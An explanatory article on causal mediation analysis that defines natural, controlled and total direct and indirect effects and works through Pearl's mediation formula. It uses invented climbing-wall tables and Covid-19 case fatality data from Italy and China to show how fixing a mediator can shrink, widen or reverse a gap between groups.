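# Estimating natural direct effects and comparing groups with a mediator held fixed

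## What the natural direct effect measures

In causal inference, the natural direct effect is the difference in outcome between two groups that remains when members of the second group have the mediator value they would have had in the first. A mediator is a variable through which group membership affects the outcome. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) introduced the idea, and *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave it its usual name. Medical researchers, psychologists and courts in discrimination cases have had reason to want this quantity, and researchers who study neural networks now compute it too.

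A is the variable being compared, with the value 0 for the reference group and 1 for the comparison group (no drug and drug, say, or men and women). Y is the outcome, and M is the mediator, a variable that A affects and that in turn affects Y. Pearl uses Hesslow's 1976 example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis (blood clots) but also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. The pill therefore raises the risk by one route and lowers it by another, with pregnancy as the mediator on the second route. The overall effect will vary with marriage patterns and anything else that changes how often women get pregnant, but Pearl argues that the direct effect is a stable biological relationship and so carries over from one society to another.

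Beginners often confuse a mediator with a confounder, which is a common cause of two variables, but the two differ in the direction of influence. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2020) uses the example of a programme (A) that prepares high-school students for college, with readiness for college as the outcome (Y) and self-awareness as the mediator (M). Socio-economic status is a confounder because it may influence both which students sign up and how ready they are for college. An analyst who ignores it will attribute to the programme advantages that the students already had. Self-awareness is a mediator because the programme changes it, so holding it fixed removes part of the programme's effect. Correlations alone do not show whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder, so the analyst needs to know the order of events. Where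 the order is unclear, Nguyen and colleagues prefer not to speak of mediation.

### The in-between outcome

Each student has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the readiness they would reach with the programme, and Y(0), the readiness they would reach without it. The programme's effect on that student is Y(1) − Y(0). We can observe only one of the two outcomes, because a student either enrols or does not. The total effect is the average effect over the population, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the population mean.

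An analyst can compute the raw difference directly from data by subtracting the average outcome of group 0 from the average outcome of group 1, with the mediator left to vary. This difference need not equal the total effect. Nguyen and colleagues invent eight students and specify each student's outcome with and without enrolment, on a scale from 0 to 10. The total effect is 1.625 points. But the four students who enrolled average 7.75 and the four who did not average 5.5, so the raw difference is 2.25. It is larger than the total effect because of which students happened to enrol. When A is unconfounded, as in a large randomised trial, the raw difference and the total effect coincide.

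The phrase "unmediated difference" is ambiguous. It can mean the raw difference, which is the comparison made with no mediator in the analysis, or the direct effect, which is the part of an effect that bypasses the mediator. Only the raw difference includes the effect that travels through the mediator. With the birth-control pill, the raw difference in thrombosis could be near zero because prevented pregnancies offset the harm, even though the direct effect was clearly to raise the risk.

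The part of the programme's effect that bypasses the mediator is the change in a student's readiness if the student took the programme but their self-awareness stayed where it would have been without it. Bo, one of the eight invented students, would reach readiness 4 without the programme and 9 with it, and the programme would raise Bo's self-awareness from low to high. If Bo took the programme and self-awareness stayed low, Bo would reach 7. The programme's effect on Bo then splits into 3 points that do not depend on the change in self-awareness (from 4 to 7) and 2 points that do (from 7 to 9).

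In symbols, M(0) and M(1) are the values the mediator takes without and with the programme, and Y(a, m) is the outcome with A set to a and the mediator set to m. Bo's 7 is Y(1, M(0)). One reads it from the inside out: find the mediator value this person would have under A = 0, then ask for the outcome under A = 1 with the mediator at that value. Its population average, E[Y(1, M(0))], is the crossed mean. For the eight students the average readiness is 5.75 without the programme, 6.25 in the in-between condition and 7.375 with the programme, so 0.5 points of the total effect are direct and 1.125 come through self-awareness. (The authors' own table drops a minus sign from one student's direct effect. These averages have it restored.)

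The in-between column can be filled in only for an invented population. Pearl, crediting Robins and Greenland, notes that measuring it would mean testing the same people twice, once untreated to learn their M(0) and once treated with the mediator held at that value. A patient who has already had the treatment cannot become untreated again. Estimating the crossed mean from data therefore requires assumptions beyond those of an ordinary experiment.

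### Controlled, natural and indirect effects

The simplest way to take a mediator out of play is to set it to one chosen value m for everybody. The difference that remains is the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

There is one such number for every value of m, and they may differ a great deal. The natural direct effect leaves each person at the mediator value that person would have had in the reference condition:

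NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The natural direct effect holds each person's mediator at the value it would take under A = 0, which is what "natural" refers to. The analyst does not choose this value, and it varies from person to person.

Indirect effects were harder to define. Fixing the mediator blocks the path that runs through it, but there is no variable to fix that would block the direct path and leave the other one open. Pearl's book *Causality*, published a year before the 2001 paper, treated the indirect effect as a concept without operational meaning. Pearl then defined it by keeping everyone in the reference condition and changing only the mediator, to the value it would have taken under A = 1. The resulting contrast, E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))], is the pure indirect effect. Making the same change to the mediator while keeping everyone in the comparison condition gives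 the total indirect effect, E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))].

An example from Pearl shows how far apart these numbers can be. A drug causes headaches, and a patient takes aspirin if and only if treated with the drug. The drug works on this patient's disease only when aspirin is present. Pearl doesn't specify what aspirin does alone, but if we assume it does nothing, the patient recovers if and only if they take both. We code recovery as 1 and no recovery as 0. The mediator M is 1 if the patient takes aspirin and 0 otherwise, so M(0) = 0 and M(1) = 1.

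| Quantity | Definition for one person | Pearl's patient |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 1 |
| Controlled direct effect without aspirin | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 0 |
| Controlled direct effect with aspirin | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 1 |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0 |
| Total direct effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 1 |
| Pure indirect effect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0 |
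| Total indirect effect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 1 |
| Mediated interaction | total effect − natural direct effect − pure indirect effect | 1 |

The drug cures this patient but has no natural direct effect, because the patient would take no aspirin without the drug, and the drug does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect is nonzero if aspirin is fixed at "taken". Both results are correct, because the natural direct effect holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, while the controlled direct effect holds it at a level we choose.

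The table also shows the two ways to split a total effect. The total effect always equals the natural direct effect plus the total indirect effect (here 0 + 1), and it always equals the pure indirect effect plus the total direct effect (also 0 + 1). The natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect do not generally sum to the total effect. The difference is the mediated interaction, the part of the effect that needs both the change of group and the change of mediator. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, interprets the total effect minus the natural direct effect as the extent to which the response is owed to mediation, and the pure indirect effect as the extent to which mediation alone explains it. For this patient these are 1 and 0, so the recovery is owed entirely to the aspirin, although the aspirin alone explains none of it.

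None of this arises in the linear models that social scientists used for most of the twentieth century. Suppose M = c + αA and Y = βA + γM, each plus random noise. Then the total effect is β + αγ, the direct effect is β whether one computes the controlled or the natural version, and both indirect effects are αγ. Now add an interaction, δ times A times M, to the equation for Y:

- The controlled direct effect becomes β + δm, which depends on the chosen m.
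- The natural direct effect becomes β + δc, since c is the average mediator value in the reference condition.
- The pure indirect effect stays at αγ, while the total indirect effect becomes α(γ + δ).
- The mediated interaction is αδ.

Pearl's patient is the extreme case in which β, γ and c are all zero and only δ is nonzero. Nguyen and colleagues see the existence of two direct and two indirect effects as exposing an arbitrary assumption in the question people usually start from, not as a defect in the definitions. That question assumes that an effect must divide into a direct and an indirect part that do not interact.

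### Treating men's applications as though they were women's

Pearl's hiring example applies the definition to groups of people. A is sex, with men as the reference group and women as the comparison group. M is the applicant's qualifications and Y is the hiring decision. In a 1996 ruling that Pearl cites, a US appeals court held that a discrimination case depends on whether the employer would have treated an otherwise identical person of another race, age or sex differently. The dispute is not about how sex comes to affect qualifications.

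Pearl treats the natural direct effect as a literal translation of that test. It is the expected change in men's hiring if employers were told to treat men's applications as though they were women's. The men keep their qualifications, and only the employer's response to the applicant's sex changes. A negative value means that employers would hire fewer of these men if they treated them as women. The pure indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men had the same distribution of qualifications as women and employers still treated them as men.

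The size of the direct effect can depend on which group's qualifications are held fixed. The natural direct effect uses men's qualifications, and the total direct effect uses women's. The total direct effect compares the rate at which employers now hire women with the rate at which they would hire the same women if they treated their applications as men's. Suppose an employer applies a double standard only to weak applicants, and that the women who apply are mostly strong and the men mostly weak. Treating the men's applications as women's would then change many decisions, while treating the women's as men's would change few. Reporting a single "direct effect of sex" from such data leaves unclear which of the two effects was estimated.

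### Prescriptive and descriptive questions

Pearl calls the question behind the controlled direct effect prescriptive and the one behind the natural direct effect descriptive. A doctor asking the prescriptive question wants to know whether an untreated patient would improve if treated while taking a predetermined dose of aspirin. The descriptive question is whether the patient would improve if treated while taking the same dose of aspirin as now. Only the descriptive question requires knowledge of how the individual behaves.

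Someone deciding whether the drug benefits the population, with people taking aspirin as they please, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effect, both with and without aspirin. A manufacturer that wants to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches needs the natural direct effect, which predicts the result of removing the drug's effect on headaches and leaving everything else unchanged. The controlled direct effect doesn't answer the manufacturer's question because it fixes one dose of aspirin for everybody, whereas real patients take different amounts for reasons unrelated to the drug. Assuming that nobody has headaches would also be wrong, since people get them from other causes too. Pearl gives a similar business example, in which a firm wants to know how a decision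 would turn out if it kept the decision secret from a competitor and so prevented the competitor's reaction.

Indirect effects can also inform decisions. If the law forbids employers to ask about an applicant's sex, and nothing else in the application reveals it, any remaining difference in hiring comes through qualifications, and the indirect effect estimated from older data predicts how large it will be. In the 2014 article, Pearl describes a government that is choosing between two expensive policies, gender-blind hiring and education reform, and wants to know in advance which would reduce the disparity more.

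The manufacturer's example works because somebody can change the drug. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, examine a similar example about nicotine-free cigarettes. If nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in tobacco do not affect blood pressure, then the rate of heart attacks among smokers who switch to nicotine-free cigarettes equals the crossed mean E[Y(1, M(0))], the rate for people who smoke but have the blood pressure of non-smokers. Robins and Richardson observe that this example involves removing an ingredient rather than setting anyone's blood pressure. Removing an ingredient is an ordinary intervention that a trial could test once the product exists.

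They then construct a harder example, in which nicotine itself affects the heart by two routes, through identical receptors in the neck and in the coronary arteries, and the body also makes its own nicotine. No plausible intervention would block only the cigarette's nicotine and only in the neck. People who hold that a causal claim must correspond to some possible manipulation would reject the natural direct effect as meaningless there, and others would keep it. For a practical question, it helps to ask early whether some action would block the mediated route and leave the direct one intact. If so, the natural direct effect predicts the result of that action. If not, it is harder to say what it predicts.

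### Names

These effects have several names, and the same name sometimes refers to two different quantities. Robins and Greenland used the terms "pure" and "total" effects. Pearl adopted their definition of the pure direct effect, as Robins and Richardson point out, and renamed it the natural direct effect.

| Formula | Robins and Greenland | Pearl |
|---|---|---|
| E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | pure direct effect | natural direct effect |
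| E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(1))] | total direct effect | natural direct effect of the reverse change (from 1 to 0), with the sign flipped |
| E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))] | pure indirect effect | natural indirect effect |
| E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))] | total indirect effect | natural indirect effect of the reverse change, with the sign flipped |

Some later authors, including VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, use "natural indirect effect" for the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which is the total indirect effect. The direct and indirect effects then sum to the total effect by construction. Pearl objects that this definition is redundant and that it does not describe the same direction of change, from 0 to 1, as the direct effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* combines the vocabularies into "pure natural" and "total natural" effects, which are clumsy but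 unambiguous terms. Nguyen and colleagues avoid "total" when naming the direct and indirect effects because readers confuse a total direct effect with the total effect.

Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti caused another confusion in 2006 by using the name "natural direct effect" for a quantity in which each person's mediator is drawn at random from the distribution it would have under A = 0. Most authors now call this an interventional direct effect. In the college example, Bo would get the self-awareness of a randomly chosen student without the programme, who might be quite unlike Bo. Robins and Richardson are right that this is defined as a different parameter, although the two are equal when a person's own mediator value carries no information about how that person would respond.

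## Computing it by giving one group the other's mediator distribution

Suppose that a person's own mediator value carries no information about how that person would respond to the treatment. An analyst can then compute the crossed mean without seeing anyone's in-between outcome. Two ordinary summaries of the data are enough: the average outcome in each group at each level of the mediator, and the share of each group at each level. The calculation keeps the outcome rates of group 1 and gives group 1 the mediator distribution of group 0. Pearl derived the formula in 2001 and later named it the mediation formula:

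NDE = Σₘ (E[Y | 1, m] − E[Y | 0, m]) × P(m | 0)

E[Y | 1, m] is the average observed outcome among members of group 1 whose mediator equals m, and E[Y | 0, m] is the same average for group 0. The difference in brackets is the gap between the groups at that level. P(m | 0) is the share of group 0 at level m, and Σₘ sums over all levels. If the mediator is continuous, an integral replaces the sum.

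Multiplying out the brackets gives two sums. One, Σₘ E[Y | 0, m] × P(m | 0), is group 0's ordinary average outcome, which anyone comparing the groups would already have. The other, Σₘ E[Y | 1, m] × P(m | 0), is the crossed mean.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation is shortest when A, M and Y have no common causes. We start from the definition of the crossed mean and sort the population by the value each person's mediator would take under A = 0:

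E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σₘ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] × P(M(0) = m)

This line assumes nothing, since an overall average always equals the average of the subgroup averages, weighted by subgroup size. But we can't observe the first factor, because we never see the same person in both conditions. The next line gets rid of the problem by assuming that Y(1, m) is independent of M(0):

E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] = E[Y(1, m)]

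With no common causes, the members of group 1 who have mediator value m are representative of everyone, so E[Y(1, m)] = E[Y | 1, m]. For the same reason, P(M(0) = m) = P(m | 0). Substituting both gives the crossed mean, and subtracting group 0's average outcome gives the formula for the natural direct effect. If there are common causes but we have measured them, the same argument works within each stratum of people with the same values of those causes, and we average the results over the strata.

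The independence assumption is the only unusual step. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, explain it by writing the mediator as a function of A and a noise term, and the outcome as a function of A, M and a second noise term. Once we set A and M, Y(1, m) differs between people only because of the outcome's noise, and M(0) only because of the mediator's noise, so the two are independent if the noise terms are. No experiment can check this assumption, because it relates a person's outcome under A = 1 to the same person's mediator under A = 0, and nobody can be in both conditions at once.

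The formula gives a number whether or not the assumption is true. Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen (2023), in *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference*, point out that under a sufficiently strong causal model this number equals at least four different effects: the natural direct effect, the interventional direct effect, the effect of a component of the treatment that doesn't influence the mediator (like the tobacco in a nicotine-free cigarette), and the "organic" direct effect, which relies on an intervention that reproduces the mediator distribution of the untreated. Outside that model, the four can differ substantially. They reviewed published studies that used randomly drawn mediators and found many whose conclusions described a different effect from the one estimated.

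### The calculation in four steps

In a hypothetical experiment, a climbing wall lends new shoes to a randomly chosen half of its visitors and old shoes to the rest. Each visitor then picks an easy or a hard route and makes one attempt. A is 0 for old shoes and 1 for new shoes, M is the route, and Y is 1 if the visitor reaches the top. New shoes make visitors bolder, so more of those who get them pick the hard route. We assume that nothing else influences both the choice of route and the chance of success. This assumption keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is doubtful for real climbers, since strong climbers probably choose harder routes and also succeed more often.

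Table 1. Invented results for the climbing wall

| | Old shoes (group 0) | New shoes (group 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the easy route | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Share choosing the hard route | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| Success rate on the easy route | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Success rate on the hard route | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| Overall success rate | 0.52 | 0.385 | −0.135 |

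Visitors in new shoes do better on both routes and worse overall. The raw difference is −0.135, and because the wall assigned shoes at random it is also the total effect. The natural direct effect takes four steps:

1. Tabulate the outcome rates by group and mediator level. Here these are the four success rates, 0.60 and 0.20 in old shoes, 0.70 and 0.25 in new ones.
2. Tabulate the mediator shares in each group. In old shoes they are 0.80 easy and 0.20 hard.
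3. Compute the crossed mean by multiplying group 1's rates by group 0's shares: 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.61.
4. Subtract group 0's own average: 0.61 − 0.52 = +0.09.

Out of 100 visitors in old shoes, 80 take the easy route and 20 the hard one, and 52 reach the top. If the same 100 had climbed the same routes in new shoes, we would expect 56 to reach the top by the easy route and 5 by the hard one, 61 in all. The new shoes therefore add 9 successes per 100 climbers when they don't change which route people take.

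The shares of group 1 give a second crossed mean, E[Y(0, M(1))], the success rate in old shoes on the routes that people pick in new ones. It is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.32. We now have four averages, one for each combination of success rates and route choices:

| | Routes as chosen in old shoes | Routes as chosen in new shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rates in old shoes | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Success rates in new shoes | 0.61 | 0.385 |

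Each effect is a difference between two cells. Going down the left column gives the natural direct effect, +0.09, and going down the right column gives the total direct effect, 0.385 − 0.32 = +0.065. Going across the top row gives the pure indirect effect, 0.32 − 0.52 = −0.20, and going across the bottom row gives the total indirect effect, 0.385 − 0.61 = −0.225. Nguyen and colleagues suggest imagining the treatment as two switches, one that affects only the mediator and one that does everything else. In reality the two always flip together, so we observe only the top left and bottom right cells.

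Steen and Vansteelandt put the four cells into one equation, which they call a natural effect model:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = b₀ + b₁a + b₂a′ + b₃aa′

Here a selects the row and a′ the column. For the climbing wall, b₀ is 0.52, the natural direct effect b₁ is 0.09, the pure indirect effect b₂ is −0.20 and the mediated interaction b₃ is −0.025. The total direct effect is b₁ + b₃ and the total indirect effect is b₂ + b₃, so the two ways of splitting the total effect differ only in whether b₃ is counted as part of the direct or the indirect effect.

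### An average of the gaps at each level

The bracketed term in the mediation formula is a controlled direct effect when M and Y are unconfounded. It is the difference the shoes would make if everybody had to climb the same route. Pearl therefore describes the natural direct effect as an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by the reference group's mediator distribution. In Table 1 the controlled direct effects are +0.10 on the easy route and +0.05 on the hard one, so the natural direct effect is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.09. The total direct effect averages the same two effects with weights 0.30 and 0.70, which gives 0.065.

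The natural direct effect and the total direct effect are both averages of the gaps at each level, so if the gap is positive at every level, both effects are positive, whichever group is the reference. The raw difference can still be negative. In Table 1 it is −0.135, although both gaps are positive, because it also includes the effect of the change in routes. Such reversals also occur in real data.

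The two direct effects can have opposite signs only if the gaps do too. Suppose the new shoes are stiff and get in the way on small holds, so only 10 per cent of visitors wearing them succeed on the hard route.

Table 2. The same climbing wall with a lower success rate on the hard route in new shoes

| | Old shoes (group 0) | New shoes (group 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the easy route | 0.80 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
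| Share choosing the hard route | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| Success rate on the easy route | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Success rate on the hard route | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Overall success rate | 0.52 | 0.28 | −0.24 |

The crossed mean is now 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.58, and the natural direct effect is +0.06. The total direct effect is 0.28 − 0.32 = −0.04. So the new shoes help if we hold route choices as they are in old shoes, but hurt if we hold them as they are in new shoes.

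| Quantity | Table 1 | Table 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | −0.135 | −0.24 |
| Natural direct effect | +0.09 | +0.06 |
| Total indirect effect | −0.225 | −0.30 |
| Total direct effect | +0.065 | −0.04 |
| Pure indirect effect | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Mediated interaction | −0.025 | −0.10 |

Both signs are correct. If h is the share of climbers on the hard route, the average gap in Table 2 is 0.10 × (1 − h) − 0.10 × h, or 0.10 − 0.20h. This is positive when less than half of the climbers are on the hard route and negative when more than half are. One in five climbers in old shoes is on the hard route, compared with seven in ten in new shoes. The data don't determine which of these shares to use.

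### Why the parts add up, and when they leave a remainder

To prove that the total effect equals the natural direct effect plus the total indirect effect, write it as E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))], then subtract the crossed mean and add it back:

total effect = (E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]) + (E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))])

The first bracket is the total indirect effect and the second is the natural direct effect. Doing the same with E[Y(0, M(1))] proves the other identity:

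total effect = (E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(1))]) + (E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))])

These brackets are the total direct effect and the pure indirect effect. Each proof only adds and subtracts the same number, so the identities hold for any kind of outcome, with or without interaction. In Table 1 the sums are 0.09 − 0.225 and 0.065 − 0.20, which both equal −0.135. In Table 2 they are 0.06 − 0.30 and −0.04 − 0.20, which both equal −0.24.

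Pearl, who uses only the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect, states the same identities with one of the changes running backwards:

total effect = natural direct effect (0 → 1) − natural indirect effect (1 → 0)

total effect = natural indirect effect (0 → 1) − natural direct effect (1 → 0)

The natural indirect effect from 1 to 0 in Table 1 is the change in the success rate when everybody wears new shoes but switches to the routes they would have picked in old ones. The rate rises from 0.385 to 0.61, so the effect is +0.225. Subtracting it from the natural direct effect gives the total effect, 0.09 − 0.225 = −0.135, as before. We subtract because this indirect effect is for a change from new-shoe routes to old-shoe routes, while the total effect is for a change from old shoes to new.

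If we instead add the natural direct effect and the pure indirect effect, both measured from 0 to 1, Table 1 gives 0.09 − 0.20 = −0.11, which misses the total effect by the mediated interaction, −0.025. This remainder equals the total direct effect minus the natural direct effect, and since those are averages of the same gaps with different weights, we can write it as

mediated interaction = Σₘ (E[Y | 1, m] − E[Y | 0, m]) × (P(m | 1) − P(m | 0))

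For a mediator with two levels, the remainder is the difference between the two gaps multiplied by the change in the mediator share. In Table 1 that is (0.05 − 0.10) × 0.50 = −0.025, and in Table 2 it is (−0.10 − 0.10) × 0.50 = −0.10. The remainder is zero if the gap is the same at every level, or if the two groups have the same mediator distribution. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar interaction term in the estimated effects of single components of neural networks.

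In a linear model with no interaction, Y = βA + γM plus noise, the gap is β at every value of M, so any weighted average of it is also β and the remainder is zero. Pearl reaches the same conclusion from the backwards identity. In a linear system, reversing the change from 0 to 1 flips the sign of the effect, so subtracting the reverse effect is the same as adding the forward one.

The outcome can also be nonlinear in the mediator. If Y = βA + g(M) for any function g, the gap is still β at every value of M, and the parts still add up. This works because A and M do not interact, and whether they interact depends on the scale. Suppose new shoes multiplied the chance of success by 1.25 on both routes, from 0.60 to 0.75 and from 0.20 to 0.25. There would be no interaction on the ratio scale, but there would be one on the difference scale, because the gaps would be 0.15 and 0.05.

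Analysts can also split risk ratios. Steen and Vansteelandt show that the ratio for the total effect is the product of a direct ratio and an indirect ratio. In Table 1 the direct ratio is 0.61 / 0.52 = 1.17 and the indirect ratio is 0.385 / 0.61 = 0.63. Their product is 0.74, which equals the total ratio, 0.385 / 0.52. Changing the scale can also change which direct effect is larger. The shoes help more with the old-shoe routes on the difference scale (0.09 against 0.065), but slightly more with the new-shoe routes on the ratio scale (1.20 against 1.17).

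### Shares of an effect

Researchers often want to say what percentage of an effect is direct. Pearl's 2014 article uses an invented randomised trial of a training programme for students, with homework as the mediator and passing an exam as the outcome. In the trial, 75 per cent of students in the programme do more than three hours of homework a week, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The pass rate is 80 per cent for students with both the programme and more than three hours of homework, 40 per cent with the programme alone, 30 per cent with that much homework alone and 20 per cent with neither.

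The natural direct effect is (0.40 − 0.20) × 0.60 + (0.80 − 0.30) × 0.40 = 0.32. The pure indirect effect is (0.75 − 0.40) × (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.035. The total effect is 0.70 − 0.24 = 0.46. (The article's line for the total effect has a misprint, 0.10 where it should have 0.60, but the result is right.)

Pearl's estimates mostly support teachers who might say that the curriculum itself works, over a sceptic who might argue that such a programme only gets students to do homework, which a school could achieve more cheaply. About 70 per cent of the effect would remain if the programme had no influence on homework, so 30 per cent depends on that influence. But extra homework without the programme would produce less than 8 per cent of the effect. The other 23 per cent or so of the effect comes from interaction, since homework helps students in the programme much more.

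With the programme students' homework as the reference, the direct effect would be 0.425, or 92 per cent of the total. So the same data give a direct share of 70 or 92 per cent, depending on whose homework the analyst holds fixed.

For the climbing wall, the total indirect effect in Table 1 is 167 per cent of the total effect and the natural direct effect is −67 per cent, because the two have opposite signs. Such percentages can't be read as shares of the total, so it is better to report the effects themselves, in points.

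### Choosing and reporting the reference group

The definition takes its mediator values from whichever group has the code 0, so swapping the codes can change the conclusion. If we code new shoes as 0 and old shoes as 1 in Table 2, the natural direct effect of switching to old shoes is +0.04. With correct arithmetic, an analyst using that coding would report that old shoes are better by 4 points, while one using the original coding would report that new shoes are better by 6.

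The practical decision often determines which group's distribution to use. If the wall's managers plan to buy new shoes for everyone and assign routes so that the mix stays as it is among climbers in old shoes, the relevant effect is the natural direct effect with old shoes as the reference, a predicted gain of 6 points in Table 2. If they instead plan to take the new shoes away from people who have become used to climbing hard routes and will keep choosing hard routes, the gap on the routes those people climb is what matters, and they would do 4 points better without the new shoes. If neither group's distribution resembles the one the decision would produce, we can use weights that match the expected mix of routes, which gives an interventional direct effect rather than a natural one.

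Nguyen and colleagues propose choosing by the research question when the aim is to explain an effect:

- If a direct effect is not in doubt and the question is whether there is also a mediated one, they recommend the natural direct effect with the total indirect effect. Without any mediation, the natural direct effect would equal the total effect.
- If the mediated effect is not in doubt and the question is whether anything bypasses the mediator, they recommend the pure indirect effect with the total direct effect.
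- If the aim is only to describe the effect, they recommend reporting both splits.

They suspect that researchers ask about mediation more often than about a direct effect, and they had not seen a methodological paper that presented only the split with the total direct effect. That may be why so many studies report the natural direct effect without discussing the alternative. Their rule is sensible when the two direct effects are close, as in Table 1. When the two effects differ in sign, as in Table 2, a reader who sees only one will be misled, whatever the question was.

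The AGReMA checklist for reporting mediation analyses includes specifying the effects of interest, and Mahidol University's teaching slides on it list controlled and natural direct effects among the options. Naming the effect is not enough unless readers also know which group is coded 0. A clear report of Table 2 would be that new shoes raise the success rate by 6 points on the routes people choose in old shoes and lower it by 4 points on the routes people choose in new ones. It should also give the outcome rates and mediator shares for both groups, as Tables 1 and 2 do, so that readers can calculate the direct effect for either reference group or for a mix of routes that neither group chose.

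## How fixing a mediator shrinks, widens or reverses a gap between groups

When A is unconfounded, the raw difference between two groups equals the natural direct effect plus the total indirect effect. Fixing the mediator removes the indirect effect, so the signs and sizes of the two effects determine what happens to the gap:

- If the effects have the same sign, the gap shrinks. It disappears if the direct effect is zero.
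- If they have opposite signs and the direct effect is larger, the gap widens, because the route through the mediator was offsetting part of it.
- If they have opposite signs and the indirect effect is larger, the gap reverses.

If the direct and indirect effects cancel, as they could for the birth-control pill, a gap appears only when we fix the mediator. The rule must use the total indirect effect, because the pure indirect effect can have a different sign.

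Deaths from Covid-19 in 2020 give real examples of a gap shrinking, widening and reversing when a mediator is held fixed. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares countries using 756,004 confirmed cases and 68,508 deaths, split by ten-year age group, from eleven countries and the cruise ship Diamond Princess. The country is A, the age group of a confirmed case is M, and Y is 1 if the patient died. A country's average outcome is its case fatality rate, the share of confirmed cases that end in death. The country affects the ages of its confirmed cases through the age of its population, contact between generations and decisions about whom to test, although no one's age depends on their country. The direct effect covers all the country's other influences on Y, such as hospital capacity, air pollution and policy.

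With China as the reference group, the study's counts give these effects in percentage points:

| Compared with China | Raw difference | Natural direct effect | Total indirect effect | Result of fixing age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 9 March 2020 | +2.16 | −0.76 | +2.92 | gap reverses |
| Colombia, 28 May 2020 | +0.95 | +3.36 | −2.41 | gap widens |
| Italy, 26 May 2020 | +11.44 | +3.83 | +7.61 | gap shrinks |

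Colombia's confirmed cases were younger than China's, which kept its overall rate close to China's despite higher rates at almost every age.

### Covid-19 in Italy and China

By 9 March 2020, 4.4 per cent of Italy's confirmed cases had died, compared with 2.3 per cent in the Chinese data of 17 February. Yet Italy's rate was lower in every age group except the under-tens, among whom neither country had recorded a death. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It arose because 41 per cent of Italy's cases were aged 70 or over, against 12 per cent of China's, and older patients were much more likely to die in both countries.

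| Age | Cases in China | Fatality rate in China | Fatality rate in Italy | Deaths in China | Deaths in China at Italy's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 12,184 | 0.2% | 0% | 26 | 0 |
| 40–49 | 8,571 | 0.4% | 0.1% | 38 | 10 |
| 50–59 | 10,008 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 130 | 21 |
| 60–69 | 8,583 | 3.6% | 2.5% | 309 | 216 |
| 70–79 | 3,918 | 8.0% | 6.4% | 312 | 250 |
| 80 and over | 1,408 | 14.8% | 13.2% | 208 | 186 |
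| All ages | 44,672 | 2.3% | 4.4% | 1,023 | 682 |

The last column multiplies China's cases by Italy's rates (its entries add to 683 because of rounding). The crossed mean is 682 / 44,672 = 1.53 per cent, and subtracting China's actual 2.29 per cent gives a natural direct effect of −0.76 points. Going the other way, China's rates would have produced 446 deaths among Italy's 8,026 cases, or 5.56 per cent. The pure indirect effect is therefore +3.27 points, and the total direct effect is 4.45 − 5.56 = −1.11 points. (One of the study's appendix tables leaves out China's 416 cases under the age of ten, none of them fatal. These figures include them.)

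Simpson's paradox guarantees a reversal whichever group's mediator distribution we hold fixed, as in Table 1. The converse is false. In Table 2 the natural direct effect has the opposite sign to the raw difference, although the new shoes did worse on the hard route. The same thing happened in Italy three days later. Von Kügelgen and colleagues followed the Italian reports until late May while leaving the Chinese data unchanged, and their counts give the following path, in percentage points:

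| Italian report | Total effect | Natural direct effect (China's ages) | Total direct effect (Italy's ages) | Pure indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | +2.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | +3.3 |
| 12 March | +3.6 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +3.2 |
| 19 March | +6.3 | +1.2 | +3.3 | +3.0 |
| 26 May | +11.4 | +3.8 | +8.0 | +3.4 |

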